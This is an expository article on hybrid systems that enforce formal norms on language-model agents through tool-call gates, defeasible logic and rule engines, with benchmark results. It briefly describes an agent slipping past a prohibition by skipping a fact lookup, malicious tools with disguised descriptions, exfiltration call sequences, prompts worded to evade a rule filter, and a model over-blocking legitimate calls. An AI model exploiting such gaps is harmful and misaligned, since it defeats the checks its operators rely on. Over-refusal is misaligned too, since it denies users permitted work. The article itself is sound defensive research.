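# Combining explicit norms with language-model agents

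## Norms, language-model agents and the parts of a hybrid system

A norm is a statement that an agent must, must not or may do something under given conditions. These three kinds of norm are called obligations, prohibitions and permissions, respectively. Laws, company policies and house rules consist largely of norms, usually written in ordinary language. A formal norm is written in a language with exact syntax and meaning, so that a program can apply it. Researchers on multi-agent systems, in which several autonomous programs share an environment, have worked with formal norms for decades. Language-model agents, which companies now use to answer customers and change bookings, mostly get their norms in plain English. In a hybrid system, a language model does part of the work, and a program with a set of formal norms, called the norm base, does another part.

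### Blocking a violation and punishing one

*Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, 2013) collects the standard account, on which people can break norms because norms belong to social reality and do not physically constrain anyone. Whoever runs a system of agents can therefore use regimentation, which makes violations impossible, or sanctioning, which lets them happen, then detects them and attaches consequences.

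*Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics*, by Dastani, Grossi and colleagues, uses the example of a train station to introduce a small programming language for norms. The station can put up ticket barriers, or it can leave the platform open and fine people. The sample program combines both approaches. Standing on the platform without a ticket is a violation that triggers a fine of 10 euros. Being on the train without a ticket is marked viol⊥, and the language rules out every action that would lead to a state with that mark.

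The difference between regimenting and sanctioning norms can be stated exactly if a system is modelled as a set of states with actions leading from one to another. In *Changing the Rules of the Game* (2025), a regimenting norm redirects the forbidden transition back to the state it started from, so attempting it changes nothing. A sanctioning norm is a triple (φ, A, S). If the agents perform a combination of actions from the set A in a state where the formula φ is true, the sanctions in S follow.

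Regimentation reduces the agents' autonomy, while sanctioning works only where the system can observe the violation. Regimentation also applies only within the system. A bank can make sure its ledger never shows an overdrawn account, but it cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds. Noriega, Chopra and colleagues (2013) give this example in *Regulated MAS* and add that a constraint nobody can break looks more like a physical law, such as the conservation of energy, than a norm.

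Researchers have tried sanctioning on language-model agents too. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), agents compete for rewards and read the norms in their instructions. Any agent may report another, and in the simplest version a report always removes the reported agent, which earns nothing from then on. Most hybrid systems for a single agent use regimentation instead, because of how language-model agents act.

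### Agents and tool calls

A language model on its own only produces text. A language-model agent is a program in which a model repeatedly chooses the next action until a task is done. The developer gives the model a list of functions, or tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. To use one, the model produces a tool call, a structured request with the function's name and values for its arguments. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, the developer's application then runs the call and should send the result back to the model, repeating the cycle for as long as the model keeps producing tool calls. OpenAI's *function calling* guide describes much the same steps.

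The model requests a tool call and ordinary code executes it. A gate is a program that runs between these two steps, checking each proposed call against the norm base and allowing or blocking it. Developers cannot gate every tool this way, because some, including web search, can run on Anthropic's own servers, where one request may trigger several searches before the application receives a response.

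### An airline's policy

The example throughout is a small fictional airline from *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for agents that deal with customers. The airline has 300 flights between 20 US cities. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) kept it in *τ²-Bench* and published a checked version of its policy. A second language model plays the customer. The agent has twelve tools, six that only read the database and six that change it. Its instructions contain the policy, which is a few pages of English.

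The policy contains all three kinds of norm. It obliges the agent to list the details of any database change and get an explicit yes from the customer before making it. It permits a cabin change on any reservation, including basic economy, as long as the flights stay the same and none of them has been flown yet. It also contains a prohibition: "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." According to the policy, the booking software does not check these rules, so the agent has to make sure that they hold before it makes the call. The prohibition is thus a prompt-only norm, which the model receives as text and nothing outside the model enforces. If the agent forgets the prohibition or reasons its way around it, it will change the flight and the database will accept the change.

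### One request, step by step

*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) discusses Ivan Rossi, a customer in the benchmark who holds a basic economy reservation for three passengers from Newark to Los Angeles via Miami. He wants the nonstop flight on the same day. One can see what a hybrid system would do with his request by putting it through the system in *NOMOS*, which compiles a written policy into a gate. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) tested that system on this same airline.

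The work begins before Rossi writes a word. A program splits the policy into clauses. A language model then reads each clause and proposes candidate rules, and this is translation, the step from a written rule to a formal norm. The model does it five times, because its output varies from one run to the next, and a majority vote decides which candidates survive. From the sentence about basic economy it extracts a prohibition on one tool, update_reservation_flights. No model takes part in the checks that follow. Programs confirm that the tool exists, that the condition comes from a fixed vocabulary, that the tool takes the argument the condition needs (the reservation number), and that no other rule makes a contradictory demand on the same tool. What comes out has five fields:

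| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| id | AIR-AUTO-FBD-03 |
| type | FORBIDDEN |
| tools | update_reservation_flights |
| predicate | cabin_is_basic_economy |
| clause | "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" |

A predicate is a named condition that is true or false of a situation. The two types of rule are FORBIDDEN and PRECONDITION. A FORBIDDEN rule blocks the tool while its predicate holds, and a PRECONDITION rule blocks the tool until its predicate holds. The norm base for the airline has ten such rules.

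When Rossi makes his request, the agent looks up his reservation, and the database returns his cabin, basic economy. Grounding means finding out whether a predicate is true in the actual situation. In NOMOS, a program does this using a store of facts that come only from the results of real tool calls and the customer's own messages. The store excludes the agent's assertions, so if the model wrote that Rossi had an ordinary economy ticket, the store would still list his cabin as basic economy.

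Suppose the agent then proposes to move the reservation to the nonstop. The gate takes the tool, its arguments and the stored facts, and returns either "allow" or "block" together with the rule responsible. Here it blocks the change, and the agent receives an error with the rule's identifier and the policy sentence. The agent must then choose another action, such as refusing Rossi's request. The check takes microseconds and doesn't use a language model.

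When a fact is missing, a precondition blocks the call, but a prohibition lets it pass. An agent that proposed the change without first looking up the reservation would therefore get past the prohibition AIR-AUTO-FBD-03. Yu and colleagues know this, and their compiler gives preference to preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorization.

The last part is the audit record, which stores the norm the system applied, the facts it applied the norm to, and the result. For Rossi, it would contain the rule's identifier, the cabin the database returned, and the refusal. Each rule includes its policy sentence word for word, so a reader can trace the refusal back to the text the airline wrote.

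The language model talks to Rossi and chooses which tool calls to propose, a model did the translating beforehand, and programs do the rest. But the gate checks only tool calls, and an agent in this benchmark can also act by sending a message. Under the airline's policy, for example, the agent must not offer compensation unless the customer asks for it. An agent can break that norm in a message before it calls any tool, and Yu and colleagues place policies about what an agent may say outside the scope of their system.

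Even the basic economy sentence is less clear than it looks. Rossi is willing to upgrade to economy if he has to. The policy allows the upgrade, and afterwards his ticket is no longer basic economy, so perhaps he may then change flights. GPT-5 and a Mistral model interpreted the policy that way, but Kimi-K2-Thinking interpreted the restriction as still applying. This is a small case of open texture, meaning that how a general term applies to some new cases is not settled in advance. The upgrade also causes a problem for the formal rule, because an agent makes it by re-submitting the old flights with a new cabin class, through the tool that the rule guards. A rule that blocks the tool whenever the cabin is basic economy should therefore block the upgrade too, although the policy permits it. Yu and colleagues report that this rule does block more than its clause prohibits.

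### Three divisions of labour

In NOMOS, the model translates the rules once and a program applies them. If the model mistranslated a clause, the program repeats the mistake on every call, which is bad for customers but gives a reviewer one fixed rule to find and repair. Progent, a variant that Yu and colleagues ran for comparison, has a model write and update the rules for each user's task. Translation therefore continues while the agent works, though a program still checks every call.

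Other systems also let the model supply facts at run time. The airline sells insurance that gives a full refund to customers who cancel for health or weather reasons. The database shows whether a customer bought it, but not whether "my daughter has a fever" is a health reason, so a person or a model has to read the message and decide. If a model does, the program still draws the conclusion, but from a fact that is only as reliable as the model's reading. VeriGuard, as Yu and colleagues describe it, works in roughly this way. A verifier proves properties of the policy code in advance, and at each check a language model maps the agent's data onto the arguments the code expects.

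In the third arrangement, the model makes the decision and has a logic engine, a program that derives conclusions from formal statements, as one of its tools. The model describes the situation to the engine, gets an answer, such as that the change is forbidden, and then chooses what to do. The formal norms inform the action but don't control it, since the model may skip the query, describe the situation wrongly or act against the answer. ShieldAgent and GuardAgent come close to this arrangement, but in both the model that does the judging is a guard placed over the agent. ShieldAgent turns policy documents into rules with probabilities attached, and its guard model reasons over them at run time. GuardAgent's guard model writes and runs checking code for each request.

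### Formal norms and norms in plain language

Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, compare how classic multi-agent systems and language-model agents express norms and handle violations. In a classic system, a designer might write O(agent_A, pay_fee) IF enters_park, where O stands for obligation (F and P stand for prohibition and permission). Monitoring agents watch for violations and impose fines or exclusion, or the agents sanction one another. If the agents follow such rules, the designer can prove that some bad states never occur. For a language-model agent, the norm is a sentence in the instructions, for instance that it must always respect user privacy. Enforcement happens mostly beforehand, in training on human feedback, and in the model's own reasoning about whether a request conflicts with its instructions. This is far more flexible, but nobody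 can say exactly how the model interprets "privacy". Bădică and colleagues expect future systems to be hybrids, but the field disagrees about which part such systems should mainly rely on.

In *Agentifying Agentic AI*, Dignum and Dignum (2025) argue that current agents lack the explicit norms, roles and institutions that multi-agent research developed over three decades, and they want to build on that work. It includes electronic institutions, which are software environments that structure interaction by roles and rules. Traditional agents are controllable but limited, whereas a language model will produce a decision in any situation, sometimes a harmful one. For example, when asked to book a second conference trip like one it has already booked, it may choose a return flight on the morning of the last day because that flight is on sale. Dignum and Dignum think a wrong action is in some sense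 worse than none, since other agents may build on it before the user notices. They propose starting from a traditional agent, letting a language model handle the practical details of a complex action, and having the agent check that the action had the expected result. They also want norms to be more than constraints, and they point out that a norm's importance shows when people decide to break it. Everyone accepts, for instance, that a man will speed to get his partner to hospital when she is about to give birth. Explicit norms should let an agent reason about such cases, which they think foundation models learn poorly from data because violations are rare and varied.

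The opposing view is that language models make formal encoding unnecessary. Savarimuthu, Ranathunga and Cranefield (2024), in *Harnessing the power of LLMs for normative reasoning in MASs*, call traditional symbolic reasoning brittle and point out that norms change in open systems, so no designer can write them all down beforehand. People already state and discuss norms in natural language, and an agent can describe its situation to a language model and ask which norm applies. In their illustration, a child under three asks a household robot for a large pair of scissors. The robot's language model identifies two norms against this and suggests safety scissors, with the mother's consent. Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026), in *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, likewise see a way to reason about norms in context "without the need for encoding norms into formal specification".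 They tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on thirty short stories about everyday norms, such as knocking before entering or keeping one's place in a line, with each story presented both as text and as a comic strip. The models had to identify the norm, who was subject to it and whether anyone had broken it. GPT-4o did best, and the models did better on text than on images, but all five struggled with complex norms.

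## Formal languages for norms and the engines that reason with them

NOMOS has only two types of rule, but written norms need more. The airline's policy forbids changes to basic economy flights but allows a change of cabin on them, so a norm language needs permissions that make exceptions to prohibitions, and a way to rank two rules when both apply. Contracts add deadlines and consequences. *Enabling Reasoning with LegalRuleML* (Lam and Hashmi, 2017) uses a sample contract under which a purchaser owes 5% interest on an invoice not paid within seven days, and another 1.5% if it is still unpaid fifteen days later. A purchaser who pays late has broken an obligation, but the contract still governs what happens next, which a language can't represent if it treats a broken norm as a contradiction.

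### Defeasible deontic logic

Defeasible deontic logic covers most of this list. "Deontic" refers to obligation, permission and prohibition, and a rule is defeasible if its conclusion holds unless a stronger rule or an exception overrides it. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, define a theory as a set of facts, a set of rules and a superiority relation. Every rule has a name, a list of premises and a conclusion:

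`r: a1, ..., an ⇒O c`

The letter after the arrow gives the mode. When all the premises hold, ⇒O makes c obligatory and ⇒P makes it permitted. A prohibition is an obligation not to do something, so a rule forbids a change by making ¬change ("not change") obligatory. A premise can itself be an obligation or a permission, which lets one norm depend on another. The logic also has defeaters, rules that block a contrary conclusion without supporting one of their own. For example, Governatori and colleagues imagine a ban on private cars at weekends when the air is badly polluted, with a defeater for emergencies that lifts the ban without obliging anyone to drive.

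The superiority relation is a list of pairs of rules. If r2 > r1, then r2 prevails when both rules apply and their conclusions conflict. Whoever writes the norm base supplies these rankings, which are not derived within the logic.

A rule is applicable if all its premises are among the facts or, for premises that are obligations or permissions, if the program has already proved them. It is discarded if at least one premise fails this test. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, compare a proof in this logic to an argument, in which one side puts forward a rule and must then answer every rule for the opposite conclusion. Setting aside cases where the facts already settle the matter, a program proves that c is obligatory if:

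1. some obligation rule for c is applicable, and
2. every rule for ¬c is either discarded or defeated. To defeat a rule s, there must be an applicable rule t for c with t > s. If s is a permission rule or a defeater, t must be an obligation rule.

To prove that c is permitted, the program must find an applicable permission rule for c and discard or defeat every obligation rule for ¬c. It can ignore permission rules for ¬c, because a person may be free both to do something and not to do it. The rule t that defeats an opposing rule doesn't have to be the rule that supports the conclusion, so several rules can together establish one conclusion.

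### A cancelled flight

Suppose the airline adds an exception, invented here, that passengers may change a basic economy booking if the airline itself cancelled the flight. The norm base then contains:

```
r1: basicEconomy ⇒O ¬change
r2: cancelledByAirline ⇒P change
r2 > r1
```

Suppose the airline has cancelled a basic economy passenger's flight. To find out whether the change is permitted, the program looks for a permission rule and finds r2, which is applicable. The only opposing rule, r1, is also applicable, so the program can't discard it. But r2 > r1, so r2 defeats r1 and the change is permitted. The program also checks whether the change is forbidden. Rule r1 supports the prohibition, but r2 opposes it and no obligation rule outranks r2, so the program can't prove that the change is forbidden.

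If the flight is running normally, cancelledByAirline is not among the facts, so the program discards r2. Nothing then conflicts with r1, so the change is forbidden. Deleting r2 from the norm base would have the same effect.

Now suppose the flight is cancelled but the line r2 > r1 was accidentally left out of the norm base. Both rules are applicable and neither defeats the other, so the program can prove neither the prohibition nor the permission.

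| Facts | Ranking | Is the change forbidden? | Is it permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| basicEconomy, cancelledByAirline | r2 > r1 | not provable | proved |
| basicEconomy | r2 > r1 | proved | not provable |
| basicEconomy, cancelledByAirline | none | not provable | not provable |

In the last row the change is weakly permitted, meaning only that nobody can prove it forbidden. A strong permission, as in the first row, comes from a norm that explicitly grants it. A gate that blocks only proven prohibitions would let the change through in the last row, while a gate that requires a proven permission would block it. The forgotten line therefore harms either the airline or the passenger, depending on a design choice unrelated to the policy.

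Adding a permission to the norm base for calls that leave every flight unchanged, ranked above r1, could also stop the NOMOS rule from blocking cabin upgrades. This pattern is common in regulation. Horner and colleagues formalize a clause of the Australian Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code under which a supplier must not close a complaint, but may if the consumer consents.

Governatori and colleagues prove that, if the superiority relation has no cycles and the facts don't contradict one another, a theory never implies that an act is both obligatory and forbidden, or both forbidden and permitted. They also show that the time to compute all conclusions grows linearly with the size of the theory, which matters for a program that has to check every tool call.

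### What is owed after a violation

A gate can stop a forbidden call, but it can't stop an agent from failing to act. Nobody can block a missed payment or a refund that never went out, so for such obligations the norm base has to state what follows. The logic does this with the operator ⊗. If the airline wants the old flights restored after a forbidden change, the first rule becomes:

`r1: basicEconomy ⇒O ¬change ⊗ restoreFlights`

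The obligation after ⊗ comes into force only if the program has proved the obligation before it and that obligation has been broken. Suppose an employee changes the flights of an ordinary basic economy booking. The facts now include "change" while the logic still proves ¬change obligatory. This is a violation, not a contradiction, so restoring the flights becomes obligatory. If the airline had cancelled the flight, r2 would have defeated the prohibition, so the change would not be a violation and there would be no duty to restore the flights.

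A programmer could overlook that the definition counts an obligation as broken if the facts contain its opposite or merely lack its fulfilment. Taken literally, this means an untouched booking would already trigger the duty to restore its flights, unless the program has recorded ¬change as a fact.

Chains can be longer, as in Governatori and colleagues' example of a customer who must pay within seven days, or else pay with 5% interest, or else with 10%. The customer eventually pays with 10% interest. If each step is a separate rule, the customer has broken two rules and complied with one. If the steps form a single chain, the customer has complied with the contract, though in the least preferred way, and Governatori and colleagues think a lawyer would see it this way. An audit record would therefore show two violations or none for the same conduct, depending on how the rule is written.

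The logic handles deadlines poorly because it does not represent time. These examples treat "pay within seven days" as one indivisible condition, so another program must work out whether the seven days have passed and add the answer to the facts.

### LegalRuleML

Organizations that want to exchange formal norms need a common file format. LegalRuleML, which the standards body OASIS proposed, is an XML format for this purpose. Besides the rules, a file records their legal source, the jurisdiction, the responsible authority and the dates on which they apply. Software can't reason with the file directly, so Lam and Hashmi translate it into defeasible logic. A prescriptive statement, which regulates conduct, becomes a defeasible rule, and a constitutive statement, which defines a term, normally becomes a strict rule, one without exceptions. An override statement becomes a pair in the superiority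 relation, and a penalty becomes a further link in a ⊗ chain. The clause that special orders carry a surcharge takes 24 lines of XML and one line of logic:

`r1: specialOrder(X) ⇒ OBL surcharge(X)`

In the same sample contract, special orders get no discount, premium customers get one, and goods in a promotion get none. The promotion rule outranks the premium rule, which outranks the special-order rule, so a premium customer gets the discount on a special order unless the item is in a promotion. Lam and Hashmi built their translation into SPINdle, an open-source reasoner for defeasible logic, and tried it on the 2016 edition of the telecommunications code, with 78 prescriptive statements.

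### Facts that nobody has stated

Developers often use a general-purpose engine instead of a dedicated one like SPINdle. The engines differ most in what they conclude when a fact is missing, for example when the agent has looked up Rossi's cabin but not whether the airline cancelled his flight.

Prolog is a programming language in which a program consists of facts and if-then rules, and the engine answers a query by searching backwards from it for a proof. If the search fails, Prolog treats the query as false, a convention called negation as failure. The exception usually goes into the rule as a negated condition:

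`forbidden(R) :- basic_economy(R), not cancelled(R).`

Here the symbol `:-` means "if". Prolog finds no proof that the airline cancelled the flight, so it concludes that the change is forbidden. Datalog is a restricted version of Prolog that cannot build ever larger terms, so its programs always finish, whereas a Prolog program can run forever. Like Prolog, it treats what it can't derive as false, and it usually bars definitions in which a condition depends on its own negation. FORGE, one of the gates for agents, uses Datalog policies.

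Answer set programming (ASP) looks similar, but its engine computes sets of conclusions, called answer sets, that are consistent with the rules. A program can have one answer set, several or none. ASP can also distinguish "known to be false" from "not known to be true", so a norm base can treat an unchecked flight differently from one the airline has confirmed.

An SMT solver decides whether logical constraints, including arithmetic ones, can all hold together. To prove that the change is forbidden, a program uses the solver to check whether the rules and facts are consistent with the change being allowed. If they aren't, the prohibition follows. Classical logic doesn't assume that an unstated claim is true or false, so the solver finds a possible situation in which the airline did cancel the flight, and neither the prohibition nor the permission follows.

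*Automating Defeasible Reasoning in Law* (Lim, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) compares SMT and ASP for reasoning with legal rules. The team was developing L4, a language for encoding laws, in which an author can mark a rule as "subject to" another rule or as holding "despite" it. In their invented traffic law, cars may drive at 90 km/h on workdays and at 130 on highways, while sports cars may drive at 320 on highways. A car on a highway on a workday therefore has two speed limits. For the SMT solver, L4 removes the conflict by adding the negated conditions of the stronger rule to the weaker one. If the sports car rule is subject to the workday rule, its condition becomes "a sports car on a highway, and not a car on a workday". This method requires that the priorities among rules not form a cycle. They did in the first version of the example, where the highway rule held despite the workday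 rule, the sports car rule held despite the highway rule, and the workday rule outranked the sports car rule. L4's procedure detects such a cycle and stops.

Lim and colleagues give the solver inversion formulas as a substitute for negation as failure. An inversion formula states that a condition can be true only if the premises of at least one of its rules are true. A condition with no rules or facts behind it, such as "the airline cancelled the flight" in Rossi's case, is therefore false. Without these formulas, the solver couldn't prove that each car has only one speed limit on a given road and day. Whoever encodes the rules can add the formula for some conditions and leave others open, which gives finer control than Prolog does by default.

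In their ASP version, the rules stay as written and the priorities are separate facts, much like a superiority relation. A few general clauses then put a rule in force if its conditions hold and nothing defeats it. In their example, Bob is wealthy and must buy a Rolls-Royce and a Mercedes, but he may spend only 2 million dollars, which is too little for both. The car rules are subject to the spending limit, and the engine returns two answer sets, one for each car. A gate would need a further rule to choose between them, whereas defeasible logic would leave such a conflict undecided.

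| Engine | A fact nobody stated | Exceptions | Two conflicting rules without a ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defeasible deontic logic | rules that need it don't apply | a separate rule with a higher rank | neither conclusion |
| Prolog, Datalog | false | a negated condition inside the rule | both conclusions |
| ASP | false, unless the author separates "false" from "unknown" | negated conditions, or priorities stated as facts | both conclusions, or several answer sets if the rules exclude each other |
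| SMT solver | open, unless the author adds a formula to close it | negated conditions | a contradiction, from which anything follows |

For a gate, the first column of answers probably matters most. With the norms above, every engine in the table except the SMT solver would turn away a passenger whose flight had been cancelled if the agent never checked for the cancellation. The solver would reveal that something was missing, but someone would still have to decide what the gate should do in that case. Lim and colleagues had not yet compared the two approaches on real laws, and L4 did not yet cover obligations and permissions.

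### The same decisions by rules, scores and a model

Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, ran an experiment in which an ASP program, ordinary code and a language model all made the same security decisions. ToolGuardian stands between an agent and tools that outsiders have written. It first decides whether to admit a tool at all, and later whether a particular call suits the current task. Other programs collect evidence and turn it into facts, and the policy reasons only over these facts. One of the illustrative ASP rules rejects any tool that can both run shell commands and reach the network:

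`deny(Tool) :- capability(Tool, shell_exec), network_access(Tool).`

The code used risk scores and thresholds. The model was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with the policy in its prompt. Ravindran and Deochake tested all three on 16 tools. Eight were harmless, and the other eight were copies of real tools that hid malicious behaviour behind unchanged descriptions.

The layers of evidence were, in order, the tool's description, its system calls, its behaviour in a mock environment, and its source code. The table gives overall accuracy and the F1 score for rejecting malicious tools, which combines the share of malicious tools a policy caught with the share of its rejections that were correct.

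| Evidence | ASP rules | Scores in code | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 0.56 (50%) | 0.56 (50%) | no rejections (50%) |
| + system calls | 0.77 (81%) | 0.77 (81%) | 0.40 (63%) |
| + observed behaviour | 0.86 (88%) | 0.86 (88%) | 0.86 (88%) |
| + source code | 0.82 (81%) | 0.76 (69%) | 0.82 (81%) |

With little evidence, the model warned about five of the malicious tools based on their descriptions but rejected none. Given evidence of how the tools behaved, it did as well as the rules. Adding the source code then made the decisions worse, because it also revealed powerful functions in harmless tools. With the source code included, the scoring code caught all eight malicious tools but also rejected five harmless ones, while the ASP rules and the model each caught seven and rejected two harmless ones. With only 16 tools, a single decision changes the accuracy by about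 six points, so small differences mean little. With all the evidence, none of the policies admitted any harmless tool without restrictions.

For individual calls there were 20 scenarios, eight of them with several steps. In one, an agent reads records from a database and then updates a project on GitHub. Each step is fine alone, but together they could carry private data out of the company. All three policies got all 20 right, though Ravindran and Deochake wrote the scenarios together with the rules. When they removed the explicit rules, including the table of risky combinations, from the model's prompt but left the facts in, accuracy fell to 75%. The model wrongly allowed one scenario and wrongly blocked four. The reported scores imply that only six of the 20 were permissible, so it blocked most of the legitimate work. The scoring code also did badly without its rules for combinations, allowing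 four dangerous sequences.

So the ASP engine was no more accurate than a model given the same facts and explicit rules. But it gave the same answer every time, produced a derivation that a reviewer can inspect, and used negligible compute, whereas the model needed about 2,700 input tokens for each decision on a call. Ravindran and Deochake also note that "determinism is not the same as correctness".

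### Tax law and insurance in Prolog

People wrote the rules in ToolGuardian, but research on statutes and contracts also studies models that have to write some or all of the rules themselves. Much of this research uses SARA, a set of nine lightly edited sections of the US tax code with 376 invented cases. According to *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (2023), the hand-written Prolog version of the statutes and cases answers every question correctly. *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (2020), which introduced SARA, lists the drawbacks of this approach: experts have to write the program, someone has to turn each case into facts, and a small mistake can ruin the result.

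*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested language models on the 100 cases that ask how much tax a person owes. The model answered directly, translated both the statutes and the case into Prolog, or translated only the case, given hand-written Prolog statutes and five similar cases already translated. If the program crashed or ran for more than ten seconds, the system refused to answer. Each cell below gives the number of correct, wrong and refused answers.

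| Model | Direct answer | Model writes statutes and case | Model writes only the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48 / 52 / 0 | 39 / 31 / 30 | 87 / 8 / 5 |
| o3 | 56 / 44 / 0 | 75 / 15 / 10 | 81 / 13 / 6 |
| GPT-5 | 76 / 24 / 0 | 53 / 13 / 34 | 86 / 9 / 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74 / 26 / 0 | 38 / 10 / 52 | 40 / 16 / 44 |

When the models had to write the whole program, Prolog helped o3 but lowered the number of correct answers for the other three. All four gave fewer wrong answers, because many bad translations failed to run. Whether fewer wrong answers make up for the lost correct ones depends on what errors cost. Jurayj and colleagues calculated the average cost per taxpayer if the provider paid for mistakes, counting any overpayment in full, 20% of a substantial underpayment, and $270 for each refusal, the average cost of filing a US tax return. For GPT-5, the average was $299 when it answered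 directly and $123 when it wrote the whole program, though it got 23 fewer cases right with the program. With the hand-written statutes, the average was $16. The margins of error are wide, and for the direct answers the margin is almost as large as the estimate.

Two methods can also check each other. Jurayj and colleagues had GPT-4.1 answer each case both directly and through a program based on the hand-written statutes, and accepted an answer only when the two matched. This combination answered 47 cases, all correctly, and declined the other 53.

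*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to 6,232 tasks on taxes, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and housing law, and reported results for the hardest ones. The model had to encode the statutes itself for each case. On baggage fees, o3 got 38% right when it answered directly, 19% when it wrote Prolog without examples, and 91% when the prompt included example programs. On yes-or-no tax questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 70 out of 100 with direct answers to 44 with Prolog. On tax amounts, Prolog raised GPT-5.1 from 16% to 44% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 41% to 22%. The sets of hardest tasks contain 28 to 80 tasks each, the margins of error are often above 15 points, and all the models date from 2025. Still, the benefit of an engine clearly varied with the task and the model.

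Dou and colleagues also classified the errors in the generated programs, using cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed on every attempt. In housing law, more than 90% of the errors came from applying the wrong rule. On tax amounts, the most common error was a wrong fact, such as the wrong filing status. The engine runs such a program as written and returns a wrong answer with a complete trace.

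How well models encode insurance contracts also depends on what people supply. In *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning*, Kant, Nabi and colleagues (2025) asked models whether a simplified hospital policy covered nine claims. GPT-4o got 78% right when asked directly and 60% when it encoded the policy and the claims in Prolog without help. In some trials, DeepSeek-R1 joined exclusions with "and" where the policy uses "or", so an exclusion applied only if the claimant was, say, both over 80 and a firefighter on duty. When the models were given a list of the facts that any valid claim contains, GPT-4o's programs answered all nine correctly in every trial. On two longer sections of a real student health plan, OpenAI's o1 reached 95% and 87% with this help, and GPT-4o reached 56% and 37%. For women aged 39 and over, the plan requires a hormone test within the past six months, and from 40 it applies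 stricter limits to the results. GPT-4o encoded the boundary at 40 but left out the one at 39.

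## Translating written rules into formal norms

GPT-4o's missing boundary at 39 is a translation error, and no reasoning engine can find it, because the engine has only the translated rules. People make such errors too, and they work slowly. Horner and colleagues estimate that an experienced coder translates four or five pages a day. They also cite an experiment in which three experienced coders wrote the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act in defeasible deontic logic. Working independently, the coders agreed on about 3% of the rules, even counting rules with the same meaning in different words. After they settled on a common list of terms, they agreed on 26% to 53%. Only a court can give an authoritative interpretation, and only for provisions that come up in a case. A translation therefore rarely has an authoritative version to compare it with, and much of the recent work is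 about how to check translations without one.

### From a document to a set of rules

Most systems follow similar steps. They split the document into clauses, choose a vocabulary of predicates, map each clause to one or more rules, merge duplicates, check the result and repair what fails. Each step can lose some of the document's meaning.

The amount of text a model reads at once affects how well it translates rules. In *Executable Governance for AI*, Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025) turned four documents into machine-readable rules: parts of the EU AI Act, a risk framework from the US standards institute NIST, the US rule on medical privacy (HIPAA) and Microsoft's standard for responsible AI. When the model read single sentences, it missed qualifiers in the neighbouring ones. When it read overlapping groups of sentences, it wrote the same rule several times. Whole paragraphs worked best.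 Horner and colleagues had to cut up articles of four or five pages, and found that the model lost details when the pieces were long and was less likely to reuse its own terms when they were short.

Two rules can interact only if they use the same predicate, so a translation must reuse terms. In Horner and colleagues' study, the experts used one predicate for complaints that a supplier can resolve within 15 days, but the models produced resolveIn15Days, resolvedBy15Days and cannotResolveIn15Days for different clauses. An engine treats these as three unrelated conditions. Listing the earlier names in the prompt made the models reuse them more often, but in the wrong places. Cross-references failed in a similar way. One clause lets a supplier close a complaint if it has complied with clause 8.2.1(c). The models created a suitable predicate for this compliance, but their rules for 8.2.1(c) never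 used it, so the permission could never apply.

The alternative is to fix the vocabulary first. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) prepared nearly 200 predicates for Texas traffic and wildlife law. They sketched the vocabulary by hand, had a language model extend it, and edited the result. A fixed vocabulary will lack a predicate that some rule needs, and in such cases the models substituted different approximations on different attempts.

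Merging removes duplicates but can also remove content. Datla and colleagues' pipeline merged 522 extracted rules into 427. For example, it combined two duties from one article of the EU AI Act, one to document that synthetic or anonymised data would not suffice for detecting bias and one to record why alternatives would not work. In a test with GPT-5-mini, merging lowered the share of relevant passages with at least one rule from 94% to 89%. In the repair step, one model call looked for missing fields and for conflicts between a requirement and its exceptions, and another edited the rule as lightly as possible. Repair raised the rules' similarity to human-written ones slightly, from 0.36 to 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1.

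Datla and colleagues' pipeline matched humans fairly well at finding the passages that contain rules, with F1 scores of 0.75 to 0.84 on the four documents. The content of its rules matched less well, with similarity of only 0.24 to 0.30, so their claim of a close match to the human rules is hard to accept for content. The pipeline dropped or softened qualifiers, mishandled nested exceptions and blurred "may", "should" and "shall". A few well-chosen rules can still be useful. When Datla and colleagues used three HIPAA rules to filter an assistant's answers to 60 prompts, most of them worded to get around the rules, the violation rate fell from 34% to 5%, as judged by a language model.

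### A telecommunications code in defeasible deontic logic

Horner and colleagues tested how well eight OpenAI and DeepSeek models from 2024 and 2025 translate law into the logic described in the previous section. They used 22 pieces of the Australian telecommunications code about handling complaints, for which experts had already written 52 rules. In the prompt, they gave the models three solved examples and told them to define the predicates, work out the if-then structure, identify obligations, permissions and prohibitions, and then write the rules.

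They also tried three variations. In one, the model received all 22 pieces at once. In another, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 44 pieces from other parts of the code. This helped after one pass through the training data but hurt after more. In the third, one model named the predicates and another wrote the rules.

Horner and colleagues graded the output with six questions. They first asked whether the rules covered everything in the piece, and halved the score if not. One incomplete answer, for example, listed the permissions to close a complaint but left out the prohibition to which they are exceptions. They then asked whether each rule was syntactically valid, had the right meaning, was correctly marked as an obligation, permission or prohibition, had the right conditions, and had meaningful predicate names. A rule that failed one question automatically failed the rest.

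For comparison with earlier work, they also counted how many rules matched an expert rule in both conditions and conclusion:

| Set-up | Rules written | Full matches | Share of the model's rules | Share of the 52 expert rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, one piece at a time | 57 | 36 | 63% | 69% |
| GPT-4o, one piece at a time | 47 | 32 | 68% | 62% |
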